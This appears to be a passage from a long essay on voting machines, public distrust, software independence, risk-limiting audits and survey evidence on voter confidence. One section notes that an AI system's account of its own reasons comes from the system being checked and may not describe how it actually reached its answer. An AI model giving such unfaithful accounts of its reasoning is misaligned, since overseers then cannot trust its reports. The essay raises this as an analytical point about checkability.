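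Garriott points out that the Supreme Court has refused to accept public attitudes as a justification in other areas of law. In *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), a Florida court had taken a child away from her mother partly because the mother's relationship with a Black man would expose the child to stigma. The justices agreed that the stigma was real but refused to let it decide who got custody. The comparison is limited, because distrust of a tabulator is not racial prejudice and a tabulator has no rights. But the case shows that a belief can be common, have real effects and still be a bad basis for a legal decision.

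*The Pandora’s Box of “Voter Fraud”*, a note in the California Law Review, proposes a way to filter out false beliefs. In the 1980s and 1990s, when misinformation about HIV was widespread, people sued over their fear of catching the virus. Judges asked what a reasonable person would fear. Asking only what an average person would fear could have let groundless claims succeed. The note argues that judges should treat voting laws the same way, by asking whether the public's fear of fraud is reasonable. It also reports that Stevens and Richard Posner, the judge who had upheld the law in the lower court, later regretted their decisions in *Crawford*.

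If distrust has to rest on evidence to justify a restriction, Georgia's ban on counting QR codes would qualify, because a documented security flaw also supported it, but Shasta County's decision to cancel its contract because residents had no faith in the machines would not. This requirement leaves little of the original argument, since a legislator with evidence could simply cite it instead of the distrust.

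Somebody also has to decide which fears are reasonable. In June 1986 a panel of government scientists might well have dismissed the doubts of Cumbria's farmers. That risk is a reason to let distrust trigger an inquiry even when little evidence supports it. A public recount, for example, tests whether the machines miscounted, while banning the machines would mean assuming they did.

### Whose distrust counts

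People distrust different things about elections. In early 2008, Ansolabehere and Persily found that 53% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats thought voter impersonation happened somewhat or very often. In their 2007 survey, Democrats were slightly more likely than Republicans to say that stealing or tampering with votes was very common. After 2020, mainly Republicans feared that voting machines had been tampered with. A law based on one party's distrust in one year may seem to address the wrong problem after the next election.

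A legislature is likely to act on the distrust its majority feels. Georgia's Senate proposed hand recounts in 2026 to reassure people who doubted the voting machines, but the proposal gave Democrats a new reason for suspicion.

Courts face the same conflict. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Mississippi may count ballots mailed on time that arrive after Election Day, according to Ohio State University's *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Mississippi Law Permitting Counting of Mail-In Ballots* (2026). A dissenting justice warned that late ballots risk "further undermining the public’s confidence in election integrity", as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Supreme Court Rules Against Republicans’ Attempt to Restrict Vote by Mail*. But voters who mail their ballots on time are unlikely to gain confidence if officials discard those ballots because the mail was slow. The majority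 decided the case on the wording of federal statutes, so it didn't need to choose whose confidence to protect.

Some people distrust the voting system as a whole. Among people who thought in 2007 that illegal voting was very common, 59% also thought vote theft was very common. Banning one device is unlikely to satisfy someone who suspects the whole process. The German court's approach handles this better because it gives every citizen the same right to check the count, so nobody has to decide which party's suspicions justify a law.

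### The German test and AI that nobody can explain

Many AI systems learn from examples by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, and even their makers often can't explain why one gave a particular answer. That wouldn't automatically make it unconstitutional to use them in a German election. Few voters can explain how a ballot scanner works either, and the court was willing to allow scanners because people can count the same paper ballots by hand. Citizens have to be able to check the result of each essential step without relying on the machine, even if they don't understand how it works.

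Under this view, software that interprets unclear marks on paper ballots could probably be allowed. If it counts a half-filled oval as a vote, people may not know exactly why, but anyone can look at the oval. Officials would have to keep the ballots and let observers see the ones the software had interpreted.

Signature software is a harder case because it helps decide whether a ballot is counted, which looks like an essential step. Citizens need no technical knowledge to compare two signatures, but Herndon's experiment showed that they can't do it reliably. A check by human staff has the same problem, so removing the software wouldn't solve it.

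Voters know whether a signature in their name is genuine, so an election office could tell each voter whether it had accepted or rejected an envelope in that voter's name. Voters whose signatures the software had wrongly rejected could confirm them, and voters who had never sent a ballot would learn that someone else had sent one in their name. Some voters would miss the message, so a few mistakes would remain. A German court might tolerate that, since it already accepts weaker public checks for mail voting. But it accepts them so that more people can vote, and an office that can check signatures without software would have to show that the software also helps more people vote.

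Several common ways of making AI more transparent would fail the test. Publishing the model would help citizens even less than publishing the Nedap source code, because specialists can read ordinary code but often can't trace a decision through a large AI model. A good score on an official accuracy test resembles Nedap's certificate, which showed only that a sample machine had worked before the election.

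Asking the AI to explain its decision doesn't solve the problem either. The Nedap machines could display a checksum, a short code calculated from the software, for officials to compare with that of the approved version. One of the complainants pointed out that the installed software calculated its own checksum, so someone who altered the software could make it display the expected code. An AI system's account of its reasons also comes from the system being checked, and it may not describe how the system reached its answer.

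The German principle applies to elections, so a legislature that wanted the same protection elsewhere would have to write it into law. Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to add up the income on an applicant's pay slips. The applicant can redo the sum, so the system passes the German test. Now suppose the AI predicts which applicants will commit fraud, and the agency turns them away. Nobody can check the prediction about an applicant who was turned away, because she never received the money and can't prove she would have been honest. Under the German test, the agency couldn't refuse her because of the prediction, however accurate its predictions had been on average. It could still use the prediction to decide whose documents a person should examine, as long as the documents settled the case and the applicant could see them. Even then, the agency might examine one group of applicants far more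 often than the rest, and no applicant could tell from her own file.

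## The view that systems should be made checkable

Most applicants will never check a benefits agency's calculations, and most voters will never watch a count. In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, *A Question of Trust*, and in later talks, Onora O'Neill argued that people can still rely on work they haven't checked, as long as they have good enough evidence to judge whom to rely on and for what. She thinks the aim should be well-placed trust, which means trusting the trustworthy and distrusting the rest, rather than rebuilding trust. Bernard Madoff's clients trusted him while he was stealing their savings, and more trust would only have increased their losses.

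On this view, institutions can't make people trust them, but they can supply evidence that they deserve trust. Publishing a lot of information isn't enough if outsiders can't understand or test it. O'Neill complained that British schools and hospitals produced many reports for regulators that gave parents and patients little they could use. As an example of useful evidence, she describes buying socks from a shop that lets customers return them without questions. The shop would lose money if its socks were bad, so the offer gives her a reason to think they are good. An election office does something similar when it invites a check that could overturn its own result.

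The argument requires that people who distrust a voting machine be able to find out when it goes wrong. A legislature can adopt this rule without deciding whether the public or the experts are right about the machine. The rule may still amount to a restriction, since some machines can't meet it.

### Software independence

In 2006 Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack of the National Institute of Standards and Technology made the demand precise in *On the Notion of "Software Independence" in Voting Systems*, which calls a voting system software-independent if an undetected change or error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change or error in the outcome. Voting systems are too complex for testing to rule out hidden faults, so Rivest and Wack wanted people to be able to check the results without relying on the software.

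A paperless touchscreen fails the test because its software makes the only record. A tabulator that reads hand-marked ballots passes because its software can't alter the paper ballots, even if it reports a false total. Rivest and Wack called a system strongly software-independent if officials can also recover the correct outcome without rerunning the election. Hand-marked ballots usually allow this, since people can count them. The federal voting equipment guidelines that the Election Assistance Commission adopted in 2021 require software independence, though not the strong form.

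An error that somebody could detect may still go unnoticed if nobody checks. A county could keep perfect paper ballots in a warehouse and never open the boxes. In *Evidence-Based Elections* (2012), the statistician Philip Stark and the computer scientist David Wagner, both at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that officials should have to produce convincing evidence that the reported winners really won. They considered certifying the equipment neither necessary nor sufficient for this, because a certified machine can fail on election day and an uncertified one can count correctly.

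They propose two checks. Officials first check the paper ballots by accounting for every ballot, inspecting the seals and reviewing who had access to the boxes. They then compare a random sample of the ballots with the reported result. If the first check fails, the second is worth little, because even a careful count can't give the right result if the ballots are wrong.

### A risk-limiting audit, step by step

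Stark also invented the risk-limiting audit. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes four pilots, the first risk-limiting audits to confirm outcomes before officials certified them. Sixteen states now use the method, according to Texas officials cited in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026).

Suppose that machines report 55% of the vote for one candidate and 45% for the other. The simplest version, called a ballot-polling audit, works like this:

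1. Officials list every box of ballots and how many it holds, and check the total against the number of people who voted.
2. They choose a risk limit, here 5%, and publish the machine result.
3. Members of the public roll ten-sided dice. A published formula turns the digits into a random list of ballots, such as the 212th ballot in box 14.
4. Staff fetch those ballots and read the votes by eye while observers watch.
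5. After each ballot, staff update a running score that measures how strongly the sample supports the reported winner.
6. If the score gets high enough, the audit ends and the result stands. Otherwise staff draw more ballots. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the machine result.

The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong outcome stand, whatever made it wrong. With a 5% limit, the audit has at least a 95% chance of correcting a wrong outcome. The chance that a confirmed result is wrong is normally much smaller than 5%, because wrong outcomes are rare to begin with.

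The score starts at 1. Each sampled vote for the reported winner multiplies it by 1.1, which is twice the reported share of 55%. Each vote for the loser multiplies it by 0.9, which is twice 45%. The audit can stop when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit of 5%. For example, if the first 600 ballots split 330 to 270 for the reported winner, the score is just over 20.

To see why this limits the risk, suppose the election was really a tie. Each ballot is then equally likely to raise or lower the score by 10%, so the score behaves like the money of a gambler who makes fair bets. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the reported winner actually lost, the bets are worse than fair and the chance is even lower.

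If the reported result is right, the score tends to grow. With a margin of *m*, written as a fraction, the typical growth is about *m*²/2 per ballot. A 10% margin gives growth of 0.5% per ballot, and anything that grows by 0.5% at a time takes about 600 steps to become 20 times as large. For a risk limit of α, the expected number of ballots is therefore about

2 ln(1/α) / *m*²

where ln is the natural logarithm. At a risk limit of 5%, the top line is 2 × 2.996, or about 6:

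| Margin | Ballots the audit needs, on average |
|---|---|
| 20% | 150 |
| 10% | 600 |
| 5% | 2,400 |
| 2% | 15,000 |
| 1% | 60,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the average number of ballots an audit must check, and an unlucky sample can require many more. The size of the electorate hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, just as a cook needs only a spoonful to taste a large pot of soup if it is well stirred. In Texas's 2026 race for U.S. Senate, which James Talarico won by 12 points and about 1.19 million votes, a ballot-polling audit would need about 400 ballots on average.

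In a very close contest, the method turns into a full hand count. Good Morning America reported that Georgia's 2020 audit put Joe Biden's lead at 12,284 votes out of about five million. A ballot-polling audit of a margin that small would need almost a million ballots by the formula, and finding them one at a time could take longer than counting every ballot. Georgia did a full hand count, and the totals differed from the machine count by 0.1053%.

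An ordinary citizen can watch the dice and read the ballots but may have to take the arithmetic on trust. That could be a problem under the German court's rule that citizens must be able to check without expert knowledge, although anyone can hire or become an expert and redo the arithmetic.

### Comparing ballots and batches

A ballot-polling audit does not use most of what the machines recorded. If officials can match each paper ballot to the machine's record of it, they can compare the two, and a sample with few mismatches is much stronger evidence. *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits* (Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann, 2021) gives the example of Kenya's 2017 presidential election, which had a margin of about 9%. At a risk limit of 1%, a ballot-by-ballot comparison could confirm the result with 166 ballots out of more than 15 million, while ballot polling would take more than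 1,100.

Many election offices can't match individual ballots to their records, often because their scanners shuffle the records to protect secrecy, but they can use batch comparison instead. The machines report a subtotal for each batch of ballots, such as the contents of one scanner's box. Officials publish all the subtotals, choose batches at random, count those batches by hand and compare the results. If a machine reported 300 votes to 200 and the hand count is 299 to 201, the machine overstated the winner's lead by two votes in that batch. Auditors then work out whether errors like those in the sample could add up to more than the winner's overall margin.

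Auditing whole batches usually means counting many more ballots than sampling single ones, because the errors may all be in a few batches. Imagine 1,000 batches of 500 ballots and a reported margin of 10,000 votes, or 2%. A cheat could take a batch in which everybody voted for the loser and report a plausible 255 to 245 for the winner. That overstates the lead by 510 votes, so 20 such batches are enough to steal the election. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them, auditors must count about 140 batches, or 70,000 ballots. Ballot polling, which samples single ballots, would need about 15,000. But counting a whole box is far quicker than searching boxes for single ballots, so many offices prefer to audit batches.

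Officials must commit to the subtotals before anyone rolls the dice to choose which batches to audit. Otherwise a dishonest official could wait to see which batches were chosen and correct only those. After its May 2026 primary, Georgia published the subtotals for every batch in the state. On the day the audit began, the secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, had also posted a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026) explains how to recompute the hash. Georgians can do this on their own computers, whereas the Nedap machines in Germany calculated a similar code about themselves.

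### Georgia's 2026 audits

Georgia's election audits are unusually open to the public. In May 2026, 20 people each rolled a die at a public event to produce the random number for an audit (Homan, 2026, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*). Fulton County also invited the public to the November count (*Notice of Risk Limiting Audit*, 2026). In an earlier audit, the counters read the printed text on the ballots, not the QR codes, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported.

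Raffensperger's office raised the number of audited contests from two to 20 for the November election, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia’s secretary of state touts vote audits ahead of midterms* (2026). The 20 were six statewide races and all 14 U.S. House contests. Staff hand counted 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots, with a risk limit of 5%, and the audit confirmed the results. These figures come from Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026), which covered the report by VotingWorks, the nonprofit that ran the audit for the state.

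The 99.98% is a share of "vote opportunities", each of which is one ballot checked for one contest. The audit covered 1,539,171 of them, so roughly 300 differed from the machine count. Officials said this was well within the expected error of a hand tally, and some of the mistakes were probably the counters' own. The match rate alone doesn't confirm who won because, unlike the risk limit, it doesn't take the margin into account.

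Democrats won every statewide constitutional office in the election, so Raffensperger, a Republican, was vouching for his own party's defeat. That makes the audit harder to dismiss as partisan, although many of Trump's supporters have distrusted Raffensperger since 2020. Focal News' *Georgia Election 2026* (2026) reports that he appealed to fellow Republicans with Ronald Reagan's phrase "Trust but verify" when he announced the audit.

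Georgia runs a second check, in which software reads scanned images of every ballot. After the May primary, this check covered 2,081,900 ballot cards and 1,785 contests and found 159 discrepancies, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Ballot Image Audit Proves Georgia Elections are Most Accurate in Nation* (2026). The risk-limiting audit that month covered two contests, so of the two, only the image check covered most local races.

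But the images come from the scanners, so this check isn't software-independent. In *UnclearBallot* (2019), Bernhard, Kandula and colleagues showed that malicious software could move a voter's mark from one candidate to another in the scanned image. A second program reading that image would count the false vote. Checking every image is a good way to find misread marks, but checking a modest sample of the paper ballots gives better evidence against tampering.

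### What an audit of paper can miss

An audit begins with the ballots in the box, so it can't show that a ballot-marking device printed what the voter chose. Only the voter can notice a wrongly printed choice, and only before handing in the ballot.

In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested how often people notice errors on their printed ballots. They set up realistic polling places in Ann Arbor, where 241 participants used real machines that the researchers had altered to print one wrong choice on every ballot. Without prompting, only 40% looked over their printed ballots, and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong.

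Posting a sign made little difference. More people caught the error when a poll worker told them to check the printout, and the share who reported it rose above 70% when they also carried a written list of the candidates they were supposed to vote for. A mock election has nothing at stake, so real voters may check more carefully, but they may also be in more of a hurry. In another mock election with 108 people, Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore found that 76% of those who examined their printouts noticed changes. Most people who check their printouts can apparently spot a wrong name, so the main problem is getting voters to check.

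If only 6.6% of voters report a misprinted ballot, hacked devices could reverse a close race with few complaints. In a race with a million voters, where one candidate should win by one percentage point, or 10,000 votes, the devices would have to change a little over 5,000 votes. Allowing for the voters who notice and get a correct replacement, they would have to misprint about 5,350 ballots. About 350 people would complain, or fewer than one voter in 2,800. Most polling places would hear one complaint or none, and each would sound like Stella Parton's in Nashville. Officials may well have been right to blame user error there, but they would probably have given the same explanation if the machines had been at fault, because a voter can't prove what she touched.

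A risk-limiting audit would then confirm the wrong winner, since the counters would read the misprinted names. Stark, who invented these audits, raised this objection with the computer scientists Andrew Appel and Richard DeMillo in *Ballot-Marking Devices Cannot Ensure the Will of the Voters* (2020). They argued that a voting system should be contestable, so that anyone who finds an error that changed the outcome can prove it to the public, and defensible, so that officials can prove that a correct outcome is correct. They considered ballot-marking devices neither, because a voter who catches a misprint has no evidence to show anyone else, and officials facing false complaints have no evidence to refute them. Even if everyone agreed that the devices had misprinted votes, there would be no record of the real choices, and the only remedy would be a new election.

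Appel, DeMillo and Stark therefore want most voters to mark ballots by hand and only those who need ballot-marking devices to use them. The National Federation of the Blind has argued that everyone should use the same machines, partly because a machine-printed ballot is easier to trace to a voter when few people print them. Election offices could reduce that problem by having some voters who don't need the devices use them too.

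Raffensperger's office argues that hand-marked ballots are the riskier kind. The Georgia Secretary of State's *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026) reports that the image check after the June 2026 runoffs covered 1,111,856 ballot images, and that every error it found came from a ballot marked by hand. People do make faint and ambiguous marks, like the half-filled oval in Shasta County, and a ballot-marking device prevents that. But the check compared two readings of the same ballot, so it would not have caught a device that printed the wrong name in both text and code. The result is good evidence that printed ballots are easy to read, but not that they match what voters chose.

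The dispute is partly about which kind of error is more worrying. Voters make faint marks in every election, but these usually affect few votes and leave evidence that people can examine. Nobody has found a real election in which hacked devices misprinted ballots, but an audit couldn't detect such misprinting. People who consider only measured risk might therefore prefer the devices, while those who put checkability first will prefer that voters mark ballots by hand.

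### Whether audits persuade people

The evidence that audits raise confidence is mixed. Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,000 Americans for *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* They told one group only that a Democrat had won a presidential election. A second group was also told that an audit had left the outcome unchanged, and was no more confident than the first. People who also learned the size of the discrepancy the audit found were slightly more confident that the right candidate had won, whether the figure was 0.02%, as in Georgia's November audit, or 1%. They weren't significantly more confident that the election was accurate and secure, or that officials had counted votes as voters intended.

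The researchers then showed people pairs of audited counties and asked which had the more reliable result. Posting the audit's findings publicly raised people's confidence in the result most, and withholding them lowered it most. People also preferred audits that covered more of the ballots, but the number of errors found (0, 10 or 100) made little consistent difference. Every county in this part had an audit, so the results are better evidence about how to design an audit than about whether to have one. The abstract of a later version, which Loffredo lists as forthcoming in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, is more positive and concludes that audits increase trust.

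Comparisons between states give no stronger support. An Emory University thesis, *Post-Election Audits and Voter Confidence in Election Results*, found that a state's audit requirements poorly predict its voters' confidence. This may be because few voters know the requirements. About half of Jaffe and colleagues' respondents said they didn't know how many states conduct audits.

The efficiency of risk-limiting audits may reduce public trust in them. Dalela and colleagues described an election with about three million voters to 105 Americans. At first, 70% thought that a risk-limiting audit would strengthen their confidence in the result. Then the researchers told them how many ballots the auditors would check, between 51 and 2,372 depending on the margin, and the share fell to 44%. A third of the participants switched from a positive answer to a negative one. Before they were told, the typical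 participant wanted auditors to check 6.9% of the ballots, or about 200,000.

The study was small, and asking the same question twice may have encouraged people to change their answers. The participants also got the number without the reasoning behind it, and few people would guess that 600 ballots can be enough to confirm an election result. An explanation might have helped. In a 2024 survey of more than 6,000 people, some saw a graphic about a real audit and others saw one about recycling. The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* reports that every version of the audit graphic raised confidence in elections in the place that had held the audit. A graphic that explained the process in simple steps worked best, and one about the results worked least well. The Elections Group, which advises election offices and offers templates for such graphics, published no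 effect sizes.

Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026), in *Election Transparency*, tested two formats for presenting an audit on about 2,400 Florida voters. Some saw their own county's audit report, and others used a website where anyone can look through images of Leon County's ballots. They concluded that seeing an audit can raise confidence and that the format matters. The website is closer than a press release to what O'Neill asks for, because visitors can test the claim as well as read it.

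These gains may be local and brief. The audit graphics didn't change confidence in people's own county, their state or the nation. *How Research–Practice Partnerships Can Strengthen Experiments Designed to Build Trust* (Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with videos in which Stephen Richer, then Maricopa County's recorder, explained the county's safeguards. Confidence in Maricopa's count rose by about 0.27 on a four-point scale, while confidence in state and national elections barely changed. UC San Diego's *How to Build Trust in Elections* summarizes another experiment, in which election-security videos raised trust even when people then heard unverified claims of fraud, but the effect was gone a week later. These videos weren't mainly about audits, though there's no obvious reason why the effect of a message about an audit would last longer.

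Distrustful people can be persuaded. Most Republicans in Jaffe and colleagues' survey thought officials miscount more than 5% of ballots, a far higher rate than audits find, yet they responded to most features of an audit much as Democrats did. UC San Diego reports that tours of Maricopa's election facilities raised trust most among visitors who arrived skeptical. But people who take a two-hour tour are presumably willing to be persuaded, and those who think the officials are crooked may not come.

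A distrustful voter can fairly ask who does the auditing. Griffiths (2026) points out in *Auditing the Audits* that the officials who run an election usually also vouch for it, whereas companies must hire independent auditors. The post appeared on the site of the Election Truth Alliance, a group that questions the 2024 results, so this complaint isn't confined to people who think Trump won in 2020. Public dice rolls and published subtotals partly address the complaint, because outsiders can check them without relying on the officials. Custody of the ballots is harder to check, since outsiders usually can't inspect the boxes between the election and the audit.

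Hiring outside auditors doesn't always increase trust. Republicans and independents in Jaffe and colleagues' survey preferred outside contractors, but Democrats trusted them less. The researchers trace the split to 2021, when Republican legislators in Arizona and Wisconsin hired outsiders to review the presidential election and Democrats attacked the reviews as partisan. Observers from both parties might satisfy more people than any single auditor.

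An election office that cared only about its scores in surveys of public trust might choose its checks badly. People prefer audits that cover more ballots, so an audit of two million scanned images will probably impress them more than an audit of 600 paper ballots, even though the scanner could have produced false images. By O'Neill's standard, the extra confidence would be worth having only if the office had also checked the paper ballots.

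## Whether restrictions raise or lower public confidence

Legislators who restrict voting machines to restore trust are predicting that the new law will make voters more confident. This is hard to test because voter confidence changes a lot even when the law stays the same.

### The winner effect

A research team based mainly at UC San Diego has surveyed Americans about elections since 2022. Kousser, Prather and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in American Elections Has Declined Since 2024*, compare the shares who were very or somewhat confident in the accuracy of the national vote count at three points:

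| | Just before the 2024 election | Shortly after it | December 2025 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 70% | 77% | 60% |
| Democrats | 89% | 77% | 64% |
| Republicans | 54% | 82% | 65% |

Between the first two surveys, Donald Trump won the election and no state replaced its voting machines. Republicans' confidence rose by 28 points and Democrats' fell by 12. Independents' confidence rose by 8 points, perhaps because the result was clear and the loser conceded.

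Confidence dropped in every group, so the winner effect doesn't explain the fall to 60%. The last survey, of 11,406 eligible voters, asked about midterm elections that were still ten months away, and people may trust a future count less than a finished one. A fairer comparison is with the survey before the 2024 election, when respondents were also predicting. Between those two surveys, confidence rose 11 points among Republicans and fell 25 among Democrats, which suggests that people trust the next election more when their own party is in power.

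The 2026 midterms fit the same pattern. In July, 58% of Democrats were confident that the elections would be fair and accurate, down from 81% before the 2022 midterms, when Joe Biden was president (Pew Research Center, 2026). After Democrats won in November, nearly all voters who had backed Democratic candidates were confident that officials had counted their own vote accurately, compared with 81% of those who had backed Republicans (Van Green, 2026, *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration*). A poll by an election advocacy group found more Americans confident in elections than at any time since the 2024 cycle (States United Democracy Center, *Survey*).

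Some of the effect may come from what politicians say. States United Democracy Center's *Tracking Attitudes About Voters' Confidence in Elections* notes that officials who had alleged fraud for years almost stopped doing so after Trump won in 2024. But *Can Official Messaging on Trust in Elections Break Through Partisan Polarization?* (Gaudette, Hill and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Reller, Anderson and Kousser, which found that the losing party's supporters lose trust even when their candidate doesn't allege fraud. Claims of fraud probably deepen the loss of trust, but it happens without them too.

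Legislators can mistake one party's disappointment for a general collapse in trust. When Governor Brian Kemp signed a restrictive voting law in Georgia in 2021, he said that problems with the 2020 election had "led to a crisis of confidence in the ballot box" (MIT Election Data and Science Lab). Yet Stewart (2022) points out that by the usual measures, Americans as a whole were more confident after the 2020 election than after 2016, though the two parties were much further apart.

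If that kind of distrust fades when the losing side next wins, a legislature could wait instead of acting, though it may not want to. Claims of fraud subsided in Arizona after Trump's victory, but Republican legislators kept proposing changes to the state's election system, Arizona Capitol Times (2025) reported. Priya Sundareshan, the Democratic leader in the state senate, argued that recent polling showed restrictive changes were unnecessary. However, polls can't show whether the earlier fears were justified.

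### States that changed their laws

The winner effect can make a law that does little for confidence look successful. Suppose a state passes a strict voting law in 2023, and the share of its Republicans who are confident rises from 54% before the 2024 election to 84% after it. If the share rose from 54% to 82% among Republicans in states that passed no such law, the law probably accounts for only about two of the 30 points. Good studies therefore compare changes in states that passed a law with changes over the same period in states that didn't.

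Loffredo and Stewart, in *State Confidence in Elections*, a conference presentation, compared states from 2012 to 2024, accounting for which party had won the state and the country, how close the race was, how many people voted by mail and how fast officials counted the votes. They also counted the laws each state had passed that expanded or restricted access to voting. They concluded that neither kind raised confidence among Democrats or Republicans, and that new laws probably lowered it in both parties. But they also concluded that legislation had no effect on overall public confidence, which has drifted upward since 2012.

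These conclusions could both be true if the mix of voters differs, because confidence can then fall in both parties without lowering the average. For example, if half of a state's voters are Democrats, 80% of them confident, and half are Republicans, 60% of them confident, the average is 70%. If confidence falls by two points in each party while Democrats grow to 60% of voters, the average is still 70%. Independents could also offset a fall among the parties' supporters.

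A simpler explanation is that the effect is small and the statewide averages are noisy. When a Republican wins the presidency, average confidence tends to rise in mostly Republican states and fall in mostly Democratic ones, whatever laws they have passed. Looking at each party separately removes much of that noise, so it may reveal a small fall that the overall average hides. The presentation gives no effect sizes and qualifies its finding with "probably," so the finding is tentative. Falling confidence may also lead to the laws, since legislators are more likely to pass election laws where their voters are already losing confidence.

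Other work on laws that expand access has found similar results. Trexler, Martinez and SoRelle (2025), in *Voting access reforms and policy feedback effects on political efficacy and trust*, matched changes in state election procedures with national surveys from 1988 to 2020. They found little evidence that the reforms affected people's trust or their sense of having a say in politics overall. The effects seemed to depend on a person's party and the politics of the state. The study covers reforms such as easier mail voting, so it doesn't directly show what a restriction would do. It also measures political trust, which is broader than confidence in a vote count.

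Evidence that restrictions raise confidence comes mainly from research on voter identification laws. Milyo (2025), in *Does Voter ID Improve Public Confidence in the Integrity of Elections?*, tracked states that changed their rules and found that strict identification requirements made people substantially more likely to express confidence, especially high confidence. This contradicts most earlier work, including the comparison of states by Stewart, Ansolabehere and Persily. Milyo attributes the difference partly to a new survey question that asks directly about the integrity of elections. Earlier researchers usually asked less direct questions, such as whether officials had counted votes correctly.

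The wording matters because the two questions cover different worries. Someone who hears about an identification law could reasonably become more confident in the election's integrity and still be just as unsure whether the machines counted the votes correctly.

A second paper co-written by Milyo supports this reading. *A Dynamic Cost of Voting Index* (Ferroni and Milyo, 2025) scores each state on how hard its laws make it to register and vote, using registration deadlines, identification rules, polling hours and other requirements. It then compares changes in those scores with surveys of about 200 registered voters per state after each presidential election from 2012 to 2024. On the usual questions about whether officials had counted votes correctly, confidence did not reliably rise in states that tightened their laws, except in 2020. Roughly 10% of respondents said it was "very common"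 for officials to alter the count, and a typical step toward stricter laws (one standard deviation) reduced that share by about one percentage point. The share who said the same of voter impersonation fell by a similar amount.

These benefits appeared mostly among Republicans, who also became more confident in the count itself. The political scientists Shaun Bowler and Todd Donovan reported a similar finding (LSE 2016). Strict photo identification laws raised confidence only among Republicans, if at all, and a fall among Democrats may have cancelled the gain.

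### What voters say a law did for them

People rate election laws more favorably when a survey asks about the law by name. In 2025, Utah's legislature passed a law that, among other changes, required more identification for mail ballots and limited mailed ballots to voters who asked for one. Monson and Copple (2026) surveyed 623 registered voters in autumn 2025 for *Utah Election Reforms that Win Public Trust*, a report from the Sutherland Institute, a conservative think tank. Of these voters, 52% said the law had increased their confidence in elections, and 33% said it had decreased their confidence.

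Yet overall confidence in Utah's elections fell. The institute calculates net confidence by subtracting the share of voters who aren't confident from the share who are. This figure fell by about ten points between 2024 and 2025, to 51, and the share who were very confident fell by 12. That doesn't show that the law backfired, because confidence fell across the country in the same year. Utah's might have fallen further without the law. To find out, researchers would have to compare Utah with similar states.

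There are several reasons why people's accounts of a law's effect can differ from its measured effect:

- Someone who likes the law may say that it raised her confidence as a way of saying that she approves of it.
- Few people remember exactly how confident they were a year earlier, so they have to guess how much they changed.
- A survey describes the law before asking about it, while many voters in ordinary life have never heard of it. Endres and Panagopoulos (2021) ran a field experiment to inform voters about photo identification rules, which many didn't know.
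- The 52% and 33% count people, not the size of their changes. A small gain for half the voters can be outweighed by a large loss for a third.

Voters say they would be reassured by safeguards that already exist. Gaudette and colleagues cite a national survey in which only 41% of respondents knew about logic and accuracy testing, where staff run test ballots through the machines before an election and check the totals. But 74% said they would be more confident if they knew officials did it. A legislator could read the 74% as support for a new testing law, although these voters mainly lack information about the existing one.

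The Utah survey is more useful for comparing parts of the law. Voters said that the identification requirements raised their confidence and that sending ballots only on request lowered it. Rejecting mail ballots that arrive after Election Day had a modestly negative effect. A separate proposal to require proof of citizenship had a net effect of plus 34 points, while requiring voters to return mailed ballots in person had a net effect of minus 5. A law that legislators promote as a single package for restoring trust can therefore contain provisions that work against each other, at least in voters' own estimation.

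### When opponents lose more than supporters gain

A law's average effect on confidence also depends on how many people dislike it. In surveys after elections from 2008 to 2024, voters who opposed a policy their state used were generally less confident in their state's count than similar voters in states without it. Supporters were about equally confident whether their state used the policy or not. The policies studied were photo identification, all-mail voting, automatic registration and same-day registration.

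This makes it hard for a divisive law to raise average confidence. If a share *s* of voters support the law and each gains *g* points of confidence, while everyone else loses *l* points, the average rises only if

*s* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

If a law lowers opponents' confidence by twice as much as it raises supporters' confidence, average confidence rises only if more than two-thirds of voters support the law. At 60% support, a two-point gain for each supporter and a four-point loss for each opponent would lower the average by 0.4 points.

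These surveys can't prove that the laws caused the differences, so the researcher who analyzed them also ran an experiment shortly before the 2024 election. The 15,000 participants said what they thought of various voting procedures, then each received descriptions of five imaginary elections. The procedures varied at random, and the state was presented as run by Democrats, run by Republicans or neither. After each description, participants said how confident they would be in the count.

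People were generally less confident in elections run under rules they opposed, but among Democrats this was true only of all-mail voting. In the experiment, but not in the surveys, rules also raised confidence among their supporters, mainly when the rule required photo identification. Requiring photo identification raised average confidence in every party group, and by much more than having a voter's own party in charge of the state did. Default all-mail voting lowered average confidence in every group.

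The effects in real elections are probably smaller. The imaginary elections included little except the procedures, and nobody was arguing about them. In a real election, voters have to notice a rule amid candidates, advertisements and news, and they will probably hear a politician attack it. The same surveys suggest that who wins matters more to Republicans than the rules do. Republicans who agreed with all four of their state's choices were 15 percentage points more likely to express confidence than those who opposed all four. Republicans in states their presidential candidate had won were 32 points more likely to express confidence than Republicans in other states. Among Democrats, the corresponding differences were about 5 and 6 points.

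Still, the experiment is good evidence that restrictions can raise confidence when people in both parties like them. Most Democrats and most Republicans support photo identification, even though Democratic leaders mostly oppose strict versions of it, so not every restriction should be treated as an attack by one side on the other.

### How little of this concerns machines

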